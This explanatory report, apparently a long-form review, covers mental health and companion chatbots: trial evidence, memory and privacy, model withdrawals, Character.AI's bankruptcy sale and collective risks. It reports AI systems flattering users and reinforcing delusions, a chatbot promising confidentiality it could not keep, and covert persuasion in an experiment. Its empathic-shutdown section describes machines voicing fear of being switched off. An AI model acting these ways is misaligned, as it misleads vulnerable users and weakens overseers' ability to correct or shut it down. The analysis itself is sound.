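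The trial provides even less evidence about crises, because the researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model checked whether participants were in crisis, and clinicians read every message Therabot sent so they could correct false medical advice and deal with safety concerns. These were responsible precautions for an early trial, but they meant the trial tested the chatbot and a team of clinicians together, so a company that released the chatbot without the clinicians couldn't rely on the result.

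A chatbot's label as a therapy or support product is also a poor guide to how well it responds to distress. The five therapy and support chatbots that Moore and colleagues tested did worse than GPT-4o, although ten messages each allow only a rough comparison. In *K-Bench*, instructing models to act therapeutically helped mainly the weaker ones, which suggests that specialisation adds less when the underlying model is already good.

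General-purpose assistants also reach far more people. In a survey that Moore and colleagues cite, almost half of the American adults who had a diagnosed mental health condition and used language models had used them for mental health support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received replies that were, for example, dismissive, incorrect or offensive. In another survey, some Replika users said that their companion had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. These are users' own accounts and can't show what would have happened otherwise, but they are a reason not to make all other chatbots refuse such conversations.

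Purpose-built tools are probably safer than general-purpose assistants for practising a treatment when clinicians supervise them. There is no good evidence that they are safer for someone in immediate danger, and many people will confide in the assistant they already use anyway. Rerouting those conversations to a specialised model could help people without requiring a download, but the model's developers would first have to show that it works for the people the Therabot trial excluded.

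## Memory, private disclosures and the provider's control of the relationship

Memory helps a chatbot notice danger across several conversations and can make everyday support feel personal. It also leaves the company with a detailed record of the user's private life. The company decides what happens to that record, whether the chatbot will still exist next year, and whether it will behave the same way.

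### How memory works

Products use three main methods, often in combination, to carry information from one conversation to the next. Suppose a woman spends an evening telling a chatbot about her divorce and her drinking, then comes back a month later.

| Method | What the model reads when she returns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | Short notes, such as "getting divorced" and "drinks when alone" | A note stays after she has stopped drinking |
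| Summary | A paragraph about the evening | It leaves out that she hides bottles from her sister |
| Retrieval | Passages from the old conversation that resemble her new message | It misses a relevant passage, or brings back one she regrets writing |

To retrieve stored passages, the software turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with a user's new message, finds the closest matches and adds them to the model's input before it replies. A message about a wedding with a free bar could bring up what the user once wrote about drinking, even if the two share no words. Deleting the old conversation may not delete a fact that the software has already copied from it.

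In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Of these, 114 valued the continuity that memory brings. One compared using a chatbot without memory to having a first session with a new therapist every time.

When a friend remembers to ask how a court hearing went, it is a sign that they care, because they have kept it in mind among many other things. Software can easily store everything, so its recall is not a sign that anyone cares. Memory may also matter less than users expect, since it made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

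### What the company ends up holding

Users' messages can reveal personal details that they never state. Kwesi and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary text with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of human profilers, even when people had tried to disguise their writing. Removing names from chats therefore gives users only weak protection.

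A company may also train new models on conversations. Models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data, which outsiders can then extract. Research that Kwesi and colleagues cite suggests that emotional disclosures are especially prone to this. In December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts, though it said it would leave out sensitive topics such as health. Courts and police can demand chats as evidence. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants worried that being too honest about mental health could bring the police to someone's door.

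A therapist's notes are as sensitive as chat logs, but therapists have a duty of confidentiality, with exceptions such as serious danger to someone. American federal courts also recognise a privilege that generally lets patients keep what they told a therapist out of evidence. A chatbot company usually has no such duty of confidentiality. It is bound mainly by general privacy and consumer law and by its own policy, which it can rewrite. Kwesi and colleagues report that many users wrongly believe health privacy law protects their chats.

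Confidentiality rules don't prevent records from being stolen. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, blackmailed patients with their therapy notes. A chatbot company may hold millions of people's disclosures in one place, so a single breach could expose far more people than the Vastaamo breach did.

### Which privacy controls help people confide

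Kwesi and colleagues mainly asked whether privacy settings change people's willingness to confide. They audited 87 chatbot apps and identified nine kinds of privacy controls. Each participant then read descriptions of four of these controls and rated how each would affect their willingness to use a chatbot for anxiety, low mood or relationship trouble. Participants also rated how protected they would feel and how helpful they would expect the chatbot to be.

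The table gives odds ratios relative to the option to delete a conversation. A ratio of 0.25 means that the odds of a control getting a high rating (6 or 7 out of 7) were a quarter of the odds for deletion. For example, someone with a 50% chance of rating deletion that highly would have a 20% chance of giving the other control a high rating.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling protected | Expected helpfulness |
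|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Chat without saving | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Choose whether chats can be shared | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Add a second identity check | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
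| Process chats on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Deleting an account did not differ significantly from deleting a conversation on any of the three measures. On-device processing, which keeps chats off the company's servers, ranked lowest for willingness, partly because people didn't understand it. One participant thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device. A second identity check made people feel safe from what one called a "snoopy spouse", but others pointed out that logging in is harder when you are depressed or panicking.

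The ratios compare each control with deletion, so a low ratio does not mean that the control put people off. The chance to opt out of training may still have made people more willing to confide, just not as much as deletion did. Kwesi and colleagues sometimes describe the weaker controls as reducing willingness, which these ratios can't show.

About a third of participants (116) said that privacy controls would let them be more open, about a third (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. The doubts are reasonable, since a court order in *The New York Times*'s copyright case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted for several months in 2025. A delete button that doesn't fully work could leave people worse off than no delete button, because they may write things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Kwesi and colleagues suggest showing users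 what data exists before and after they delete something.

Participants imagined these settings rather than using them while in distress, and the study left out people who avoid chatbots because of privacy. The results show what regular users say would make them confide in a chatbot, but what they would type may differ.

### When an update changes a companion

A company can change a companion so much that users feel they have lost it. In February 2023 Luka, which makes Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Companions that had flirted with their users for months or years began to change the subject. The companions kept their names and faces, but many users felt that a stranger had replaced their companion. Moderators of a Reddit community posted suicide-prevention resources. De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode and found that the more people felt their companion had lost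 its identity, the more they mourned it. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

At about the time of the change, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million, mainly because Luka had no valid legal basis for processing the data and no effective age checks. The fine did not concern users' grief. Data protection law gives people rights over information about them, but it does not entitle them to have a companion stay the same.

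OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 overnight. Knox and colleagues note that some of the complaints came from users who were mourning GPT-4o. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let staff concentrate on the models most people use. It also said that newer models had taken on some of the warmth people had liked.

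Users campaigned under the slogan "#Keep4o", and some described losing a friend or partner. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI cited usage rather than safety as its reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, although the model was involved in the April 2025 sycophancy incident and in most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* linked better coping to having a choice and a clear ending. The first withdrawal, in August 2025, offered neither. Users had no say, and the reversal showed them that protest could bring the model back. The second withdrawal at least had a date. The research relied on online posts, so it can't establish that a clear ending causes people to cope better.

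### Companions that never end, and companions that vanish

In Knox and colleagues' analysis, an AI companion has no natural endpoint, but its maker can discontinue it at any time. Both traits follow from its being software that a company runs. The software doesn't age, but it needs servers and staff, so a user who wants to keep the companion can lose it if the company stops paying for them.

Knox and colleagues suggest addressing the lack of an endpoint with companions that gradually become more independent, or whose story reaches a conclusion. They cite Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left. Adults could find such a departure easier than deleting a companion, but the companion would be telling the user another untruth by claiming to have found happiness elsewhere. A plain proposal to talk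 less often would avoid this.

In case a companion is discontinued, they suggest insurance that pays to keep the servers running, or contracts that require a failing company to publish its code. They also hypothesise that suddenly losing a companion could contribute to suicide among people who rely on it for support. They cite no study that tests this, but grief over discontinued machines is well documented. In Japan, owners held mourning ceremonies for Sony's robot dogs after repairs stopped, even though the dogs could not hold a conversation.

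### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The chief executive blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would wind the platform down if it received no acceptable offer to keep it running. Users could lose their characters, or keep them but have their chats pass to a new owner.

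Many Character.AI users had reason to think their chats were private. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the Justice Department's bankruptcy office that quotes the chatbot calling itself "a safe, confidential space" when asked about privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test by consumer groups in which a "therapist" character promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me".

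The written policy was less reassuring. In it, the company said that it did not sell personal information for money, but that it could transfer this information if the company itself was sold. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer.

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine in the standard contract that the company offered bidders. On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered the day before, as lead bidder. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the opening offer was $10 million and that the judge approved the bidder's role after the company agreed to name the bidder's backer,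 the investment firm Octave Advisors.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the proposed terms would have let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell the data. The attorneys general asked the court to reject those terms and the lead bidder. They argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and include conditions that protect users.

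According to North Carolina's attorney general, the court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data (reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

Character.ai announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand, apps and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. KQED reports that Disney's deal does not include users' chats.

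Under the winning bid, the new owner receives adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, so these users can carry on where they left off. It does not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The company denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer.

Leaving out children's accounts at least partly meets one of the states' main demands. But the company can exclude only the minors it knows about, and the announcement doesn't mention adults who wrote their chats as children. According to the announcement, the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but the states want binding conditions. A policy analyst told Smalley in October that a buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy until users agreed to a change. The states interpret the later sale terms differently, so a clear court order would protect users better than the buyer's assurance.

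As of 5 December the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and if the judge agrees, the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows whether the company had a legal right to collect and use the data. But a bankrupt company may not be able to keep the platform running while the court investigates.

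### Withdrawing a model that people love

A company sometimes ought to change an AI companion, even if a buyer has promised to keep everything as it was. Suppose the company learns that a popular model reinforces some users' delusions. Withdrawing the model will hurt people who were attached to it and doing well, but keeping it may seriously harm a smaller number. Users' protests are good evidence that they will grieve but weak evidence that the model is good for them, because its constant agreement may be both what they love about it and what makes it dangerous.

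Luka compromised by letting existing users keep the old behaviour. That respects adults' choices, and it may be reasonable for erotic role-play, where age checks can address much of the danger. It would work badly for a model that endorses delusions, because no check at sign-up can identify who will develop delusions, and the people who kept access would include those most attached to the model.

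How quickly a company acts should depend on the harm. If its model encourages suicide, the company should fix that the same day, even if the fix makes the companion seem colder. It can give months of notice before retiring a voice or a way of speaking.

Advance notice that a model will be retired gives people time to say goodbye, though it may also prolong their distress, as the sadness in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests. A company could instead reduce contact in steps, but it is not known whether this is kinder than a fixed end date. To find out, the company could randomly assign users of a model it is about to retire to one approach or the other and ask them a month later how they are.

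Character.AI lets users export their data, which saves their conversations but doesn't preserve the companion. Replika users mourned their companions in 2023 even though they still had their old chats. Someone who loads an exported history into another company's chatbot may get a companion that has the same facts about them but sounds different, and a second company then holds their private disclosures.

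Deleting all user data when a company is sold would protect privacy best, but it would also erase every user's companion. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an analyst Smalley interviewed, proposes at least requiring customers to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. Active users could decide the next time they open the app.

Many people have stopped using the platform, and they would probably never answer. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide but more than 21 million American accounts, so if most people have one account, at least 9 million of those are dormant. Their owners would lose very little if their chats were deleted by default, and a buyer that only wants to keep the platform running has little use for the chats.

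## Collective risks

A *collective risk* is a risk of harm to groups, institutions or shared norms that doesn't show up in any one user's conversations. For example, when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, it can affect millions of people at once, but nobody could tell how many from one user's chats. A chatbot can therefore pose a collective risk even if it seems harmless in every transcript a tester reads.

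Collective risks fall into four kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind | Example | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Many rare harms added up | One user in 667 shows signs of planning suicide | Totals across all users; the workload of crisis services |
| Correlated harm | An update makes a chatbot flatter everybody in the same week | Comparisons of users with and without the update |
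| Changed norms and relationships | Friends lose patience with each other's bad moods | Studies of how people treat each other, including people who never use chatbots |
| Shifts of power or public provision | A health service hires fewer counsellors because it has a chatbot | Budgets, staffing and control over what chatbots tell people |

Rare harms are hard to classify under the definition, because a transcript can show that one person was harmed but not how often the same harm happens to others.

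### Rare harms among a billion users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and of psychosis or mania. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied two of these shares by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026).

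| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

The last column assumes the 2025 shares still hold, which they may not. ChatGPT's users have become more global and diverse, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and the company has also changed how the model responds to distress.

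The underlying shares are uncertain. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, it would wrongly flag 600,000 of 1.2 billion users, equal to a third of the 1.8 million. The suicide figure also covers only explicit signs, so it misses people who only hint. Some users appear in more than one row, and many probably reappear from week to week, so adding the rows or multiplying by 52 would count people more than once. None of the figures show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

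As a rough estimate, a chatbot that responded well to 99% of 1.8 million people each week would fail 18,000 of them. Human review can't easily make up for these failures, because spending ten minutes on each of the 1.8 million people would take 300,000 hours a week, the work of 7,500 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the model's replies.

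### One update reaches everyone

Suppose a million people in distress confide in 10,000 counsellors, and each counsellor has a 1% chance of adopting a fashionable but harmful practice in a given year. About 100 counsellors will do so, and about 10,000 people will get bad support. If everyone instead uses one chatbot, with a 1% chance each year of a similarly harmful update, the average is still 10,000 people a year. But the harm would come about once a century and reach all million people together, and clinics that can plan for 10,000 extra patients a year could not plan for a million at once.

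The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a correlated harm of this sort. Another came a month later, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Both changes were crude enough for people to notice within days. A subtler change could go unnoticed for much longer, because once everybody has the update, there are no unaffected users left for comparison. A company can keep a comparison group by first releasing each update to a random few per cent of users. This works only if the company measures the right outcome, but OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked it.

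Improvements spread just as fast, and faster than any training course could change how 10,000 counsellors work. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut substandard replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in everyday use.

### When other people seem like hard work

The habits people form with AI take longer to reverse than a model update, which developers can undo in a day or so. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for training models on what satisfies users in the moment and neglecting the effects on users and society over years. One risk it raises is that easy, one-sided relationships with AI will weaken norms of reciprocity.

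1. A chatbot offers understanding and asks for nothing back.
2. People who get used to this find other people more effortful and less satisfying.
3. They put less into their relationships.
4. Once enough people do so, everyone can expect less patience from others, including people who never use chatbots.

The best evidence for the second step comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of its experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

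A second experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This gap is small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The effect was no larger among people with weak social ties, which suggests that it isn't confined to lonely people.

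The evidence for the third step is weaker. The sycophantic chatbot made no significant difference to how much time people spent with others, or to how well they felt other people understood them. Three weeks may be too short for behaviour to change, but so far there is evidence only of a small change in attitude. The comparison was also with a neutral chatbot, so the results show the effect of flattery rather than of chatbots in general. There is no direct evidence for the fourth step.

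The researchers argue that small effects can add up to serious harm across hundreds of millions of users. But adding up small harms doesn't make any one of them larger. The harm is collective in a stronger sense if people's choices affect each other. If Maya stops listening to her friends' troubles because her own are easier to tell a chatbot, her friends have more reason to turn to chatbots too. Nobody has measured whether this happens. Chatbots could also lead people to talk to each other more, since Denton and colleagues cite research in which rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI made people more confident about having it.

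### More uniform emotions

Many people now confide in models made by a few companies, and people tend to pick up the manner of whoever they talk to. Denton and colleagues suggest that users may adapt how they express emotion to match the agreeable, non-confrontational style of chatbots, an effect they call "affective flattening".

It also matters which culture's emotional style a model adopts. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) points out that Japanese speakers often express emotion indirectly and avoid open anger, whereas Germans tend to value plain speaking even on sensitive subjects. A model tuned to one country's idea of healthy emotional expression might encourage a user elsewhere to "share how you feel" with a father-in-law who would find this insulting. The paper came out of a week-long spring school and relies on argument. It did not test whether anyone's habits have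 changed.

Some evidence supports parts of the mechanism. Denton and colleagues cite a study in which people came to see their own personalities as more like a chatbot's, and several in which AI made people's creative ideas more alike. The findings on creative ideas may not apply to grief and anger.

The main objection to the theory that chatbots make people more alike is that chatbots agree with people, so they may make users more eccentric instead. The delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied fit this objection better than they fit the theory. Knox and colleagues expect both effects and doubt that they would cancel out. That is plausible, because a user might adopt the chatbot's soothing vocabulary while growing surer of a strange belief. But expecting both effects makes the theory hard to refute, unless researchers predict in advance which habits will converge.

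Opinions about AI relationships currently vary. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed people about AI's effect on personal relationships. Its *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. But the surveys had about 1,000 respondents from 70 countries, or roughly 15 per country, so chance probably accounts for some of that spread.

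### Grievances that stay private

Suppose twenty nurses on an understaffed ward all sleep badly, and each tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she isn't coping. It responds with sympathy, suggests a breathing exercise and helps her get back to sleep. A clinician might find no fault with any of these conversations, but none of the nurses learns that the others feel the same, and nobody writes to the hospital.

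This is the most original of Denton and colleagues' arguments. In outline:

1. Shared hardship has often led to public grief, solidarity and outrage, which bring people together and put pressure on institutions.
2. People who take their distress to a personal AI deal with it separately.
3. Once comforted, they have less need to tell anyone else.
4. Fewer people learn that a problem is shared, so the pressure for change weakens.

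The second step has some support, since most of the young Americans who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody about it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a 29-year-old woman who later died had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. The finding that people felt they had talked enough after a sycophantic chat is indirect evidence for the third step, though they were discussing personal dilemmas, not working conditions.

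The conclusion is untested and assumes that the nurses would otherwise have talked to each other, when many might have lain awake and kept quiet. A chatbot could also help a tired nurse turn "I'm not coping" into a complaint about staffing levels, and a rested nurse may be better able to organise than an exhausted one. Denton and colleagues also worry that AI optimised for engagement could keep people agitated and make public life more volatile. Chatbots might calm some people and inflame others, but the paper doesn't explain what would determine which effect they have.

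An experiment could test the central claim that comforting chatbots make people less likely to act together. Researchers could recruit people who share a complaint, such as tenants of one landlord, and randomly give them a chatbot that only comforts, one that also asks whether their neighbours have the same problem, or no chatbot. They could then count how many people in each group sign a joint letter. If fewer people signed with the comfort-only chatbot than with no chatbot, and more signed with the one that asked about neighbours, designers could address the problem by adding that question.

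### Less influence from other people

Grievances spread because people influence each other, often through one or two other people. Knox and colleagues use the term *reduced human social influence* for a fall in the share of social influence that comes from humans, as relationships with AI take up more of people's social lives.

Chatbots influence even people who never use them. Suppose everyone takes 10% of their view on some question from the same chatbot and 90% from friends. If the friends' views are already 10% from the chatbot, its total share is 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%. Counting friends of friends raises it to about 27%. Someone who refuses to use the chatbot would still get 10% of their view from it through their friends. This calculation leaves out what people learn from their own lives, which would lower the chatbot's share, but it shows why surveying only users would underestimate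 the influence.

Knox and colleagues fear that social norms could stop changing, because people change them partly by putting pressure on each other. They also fear that people who hear less about others' suffering will do less to relieve it, and that whoever controls the AI companions could centrally influence a large population.

Sceptics have some reason to doubt that norms will freeze. Language models are trained on human writing, so much of what they pass on came from people. Television and newspapers also reach millions from a few sources, and norms kept changing. These points do less to address the worry about control, because a chatbot can tell each user something different in private, whereas a broadcaster has to say the same thing to everyone in public.

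### The empathic shutdown problem

Computer scientists have long asked whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Knox and colleagues raise the *empathic shutdown problem*, which is whether people who feel for an AI companion would be willing to switch it off even if they believed it was dangerous. They compare such reluctance to protecting a relative who has committed a crime.

The argument holds only if AI companions make people protective, protective people resist a shutdown, and their resistance succeeds. An experiment with a small robot called Nao supports the first two claims. People left the robot on more often when it objected fearfully to being turned off than when it said nothing, and many gave compassion as their reason. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, sought a lawyer for the company's chatbot LaMDA, which had reportedly expressed a fear of being turned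 off. He published confidential material and lost his job.

People did not think the machine was dangerous in either case, so sparing it seemed to put nobody else at risk. The campaign to keep GPT-4o is a closer match because researchers had linked that model to delusions, but OpenAI retired it despite the campaign. A company controls its own servers, so users can delay a shutdown but can't block it unless they win over staff, courts or politicians. The problem is therefore most serious when people who decide whether to shut down a model are attached to it themselves.

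A milder version seems more likely, in which people's affection for moderately addictive companions makes it politically awkward to restrict them. Designers could reduce either risk by training companions to say truthfully that being offline doesn't distress them. Knox and colleagues allow an exception for makers who sincerely believe their system deserves moral protection, in which case people's reluctance to switch it off might be justified.

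### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A large field experiment has tested whether a company could quietly steer its users, the only question about influence at scale to be tested this way. Velez and colleagues built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

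| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month for everyone | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

The one-point change is small enough to be chance, though the more sensitive attitude scale showed a slight effect. The covert chatbot usually had no chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Brief mentions also had little persuasive effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views did not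 shift any further.

This is reassuring for a general-purpose assistant that slips politics into recipes and homework, but less so for a companion app. Companion app users talk mostly about themselves and the people close to them, so a company that wanted them to think less of a disapproving boyfriend, or to keep paying for the app, would have a chance to influence them almost every night. They also willingly hold long conversations, which is where open persuasion works.

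Trust might make the effect larger. People who trusted the assistant before the persuasion began moved 0.060 standard deviations, while the rest moved 0.021. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a month with a new assistant is very different from three years with Replika. In CIP's surveys, half of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their interest, although people rated AI companies below ordinary corporations. The company behind a chatbot can therefore benefit from trust that users do not place in the company itself.

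Covert persuasion carries a commercial risk. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Covert persuasion also has to appear in the text, so Velez and colleagues suggest outside auditors could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes in the answers. This is harder with an AI companion because its replies depend on months of private history. On this evidence, a companion that openly gives advice its users want is a bigger danger than one with a hidden political agenda.

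### How far social media is a guide

Much of the concern about risks to society is based on the history of social media. Denton and colleagues describe how companies first designed recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, to get clicks and likes. When these proved poor guides to users' interests, companies switched to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. The risks of addiction and echo chambers remained.

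Social media is a good analogy for engagement optimisation in chatbots, because the incentives and measurements are much the same, but a poor one for how harm spreads. Posts pass from person to person, and whoever provokes the biggest reaction is rewarded, whereas a conversation with a chatbot normally has an audience of one. Fears that chatbots will polarise the public mood therefore need separate evidence. The analogy also doesn't support the argument about private grievances, since social media made many of them public.

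Data on chatbots themselves supports the counts of people in distress, the small fall in social satisfaction and the persuasion results. The claims about weaker reciprocity, flattened emotions and frozen norms are inferences from findings about individuals to whole societies. History can make these claims more plausible but can't confirm them.

### Public care and wider access

Chatbots could replace counsellors in public care because they cost far less per conversation and public services are short of money. A service could offer a chatbot to people on its waiting list one year, then leave a counsellor's post empty the next because those people now count as served. Poorer patients would be left with the chatbot. Wealthier patients, who have the most political influence, would have little reason to object because they would still be paying for human therapists.

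Each step is plausible, but this is a forecast. Denton and colleagues say only that using AI in care settings may signal that human expertise and labour matter less, and they give no staffing figures. Evidence that chatbots are replacing staff would be a larger fall in funded posts at services after they adopt one than at similar services that do not, along with a widening gap between the care that rich and poor patients receive.

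Many people have no counsellor for a chatbot to replace and would otherwise get no support, so wider access is a collective good. It may also benefit people other than the user, as when a father calms down before he speaks to his son. Denton and colleagues accept that AI may particularly help people in places where using mental health services carries a stigma. Anyone who adds up small harms across a billion users must also count the small comforts, and the evidence for short-term relief is stronger than the evidence for most of the harms to society.

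That case is weaker over longer periods, because the relief doesn't seem to accumulate. Kirk and colleagues found no gain in emotional health after a month. The case also doesn't justify cutting human care. Therabot's trial used a waiting list as its comparison, which is right for a service that has nothing else to offer, but a service that plans to use AI instead of filling a counsellor's post needs a trial that compares the AI with a counsellor.

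## Frameworks and laws that set standards for design

A company can't run a month-long trial of every design choice before it releases a chatbot, so it needs standards to follow. Researchers, professional bodies and companies have proposed many, all of them voluntary. Since 2025, lawmakers have also written rules for chatbots that people treat as companions, and courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot's design can be legally defective.

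### Voluntary frameworks

The most practical kind of framework is a checklist. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda et al., 2026) draws on 43 studies and has more than 35 yes-or-no items, covering areas such as training data, privacy, empathy, crisis referrals and cultural inclusion. The researchers tried it on Woebot, using the company's published information. Woebot met many of the items, and the company acknowledged on its website that the chatbot was unsuitable for crises. But the company gave no accuracy figures, did not say who carried out its annual privacy assessments, and put important information deep in its website. The researchers found yes-or-no answers too crude for qualities like empathy and suggested a scale from 1 to 5. They call the checklist a minimum and don't claim that meeting it shows a chatbot helps its users.

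Clinical readiness criteria include evidence of benefit. READI, which the psychologist Elizabeth Stade and colleagues proposed for AI mental health tools, covers safety, privacy, equity, engagement, effectiveness and implementation. FAITA, by Ashleigh Golden and Elias Aboujaoude, scores a tool on credibility, user experience, user agency, equity, transparency and crisis management. Therabot's trial would count towards READI's effectiveness criterion, but a companion app that sounded empathetic and had no trial would fall short on it.

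Whether a product needs such evidence may depend on what it promises. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care. It likens a tool that promises to relieve particular symptoms to an over-the-counter drug, which should be able to prove that it works, and a tool that promises only general well-being to a nutritional supplement. The experts disagreed about whether a supplement-like tool, with few proven benefits and few risks, is responsible. Companion apps fit this comparison poorly, because an app that promises only fun can still have users who can't sleep without it.

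Trauma-informed care assumes that any user may have lived through something traumatic, and aims to avoid causing further harm. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration lists six principles: safety; trustworthiness and transparency; peer support; collaboration; empowerment, voice and choice; and attention to cultural, historical and gender issues. *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (Kollig, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 papers on 28 mental health chatbots and found none that explicitly used the framework. Peer support and cultural issues were largely absent. The review excluded chatbots with any human involvement, which may partly explain the lack of peer support. Most of the chatbots were rule-based prototypes, so the findings may not apply to products that use language models.

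The American Psychological Association's November 2025 advisory is for the public as well as developers. It warns people not to treat chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional, and calls for safeguards against unhealthy dependence.

### Situations instead of groups

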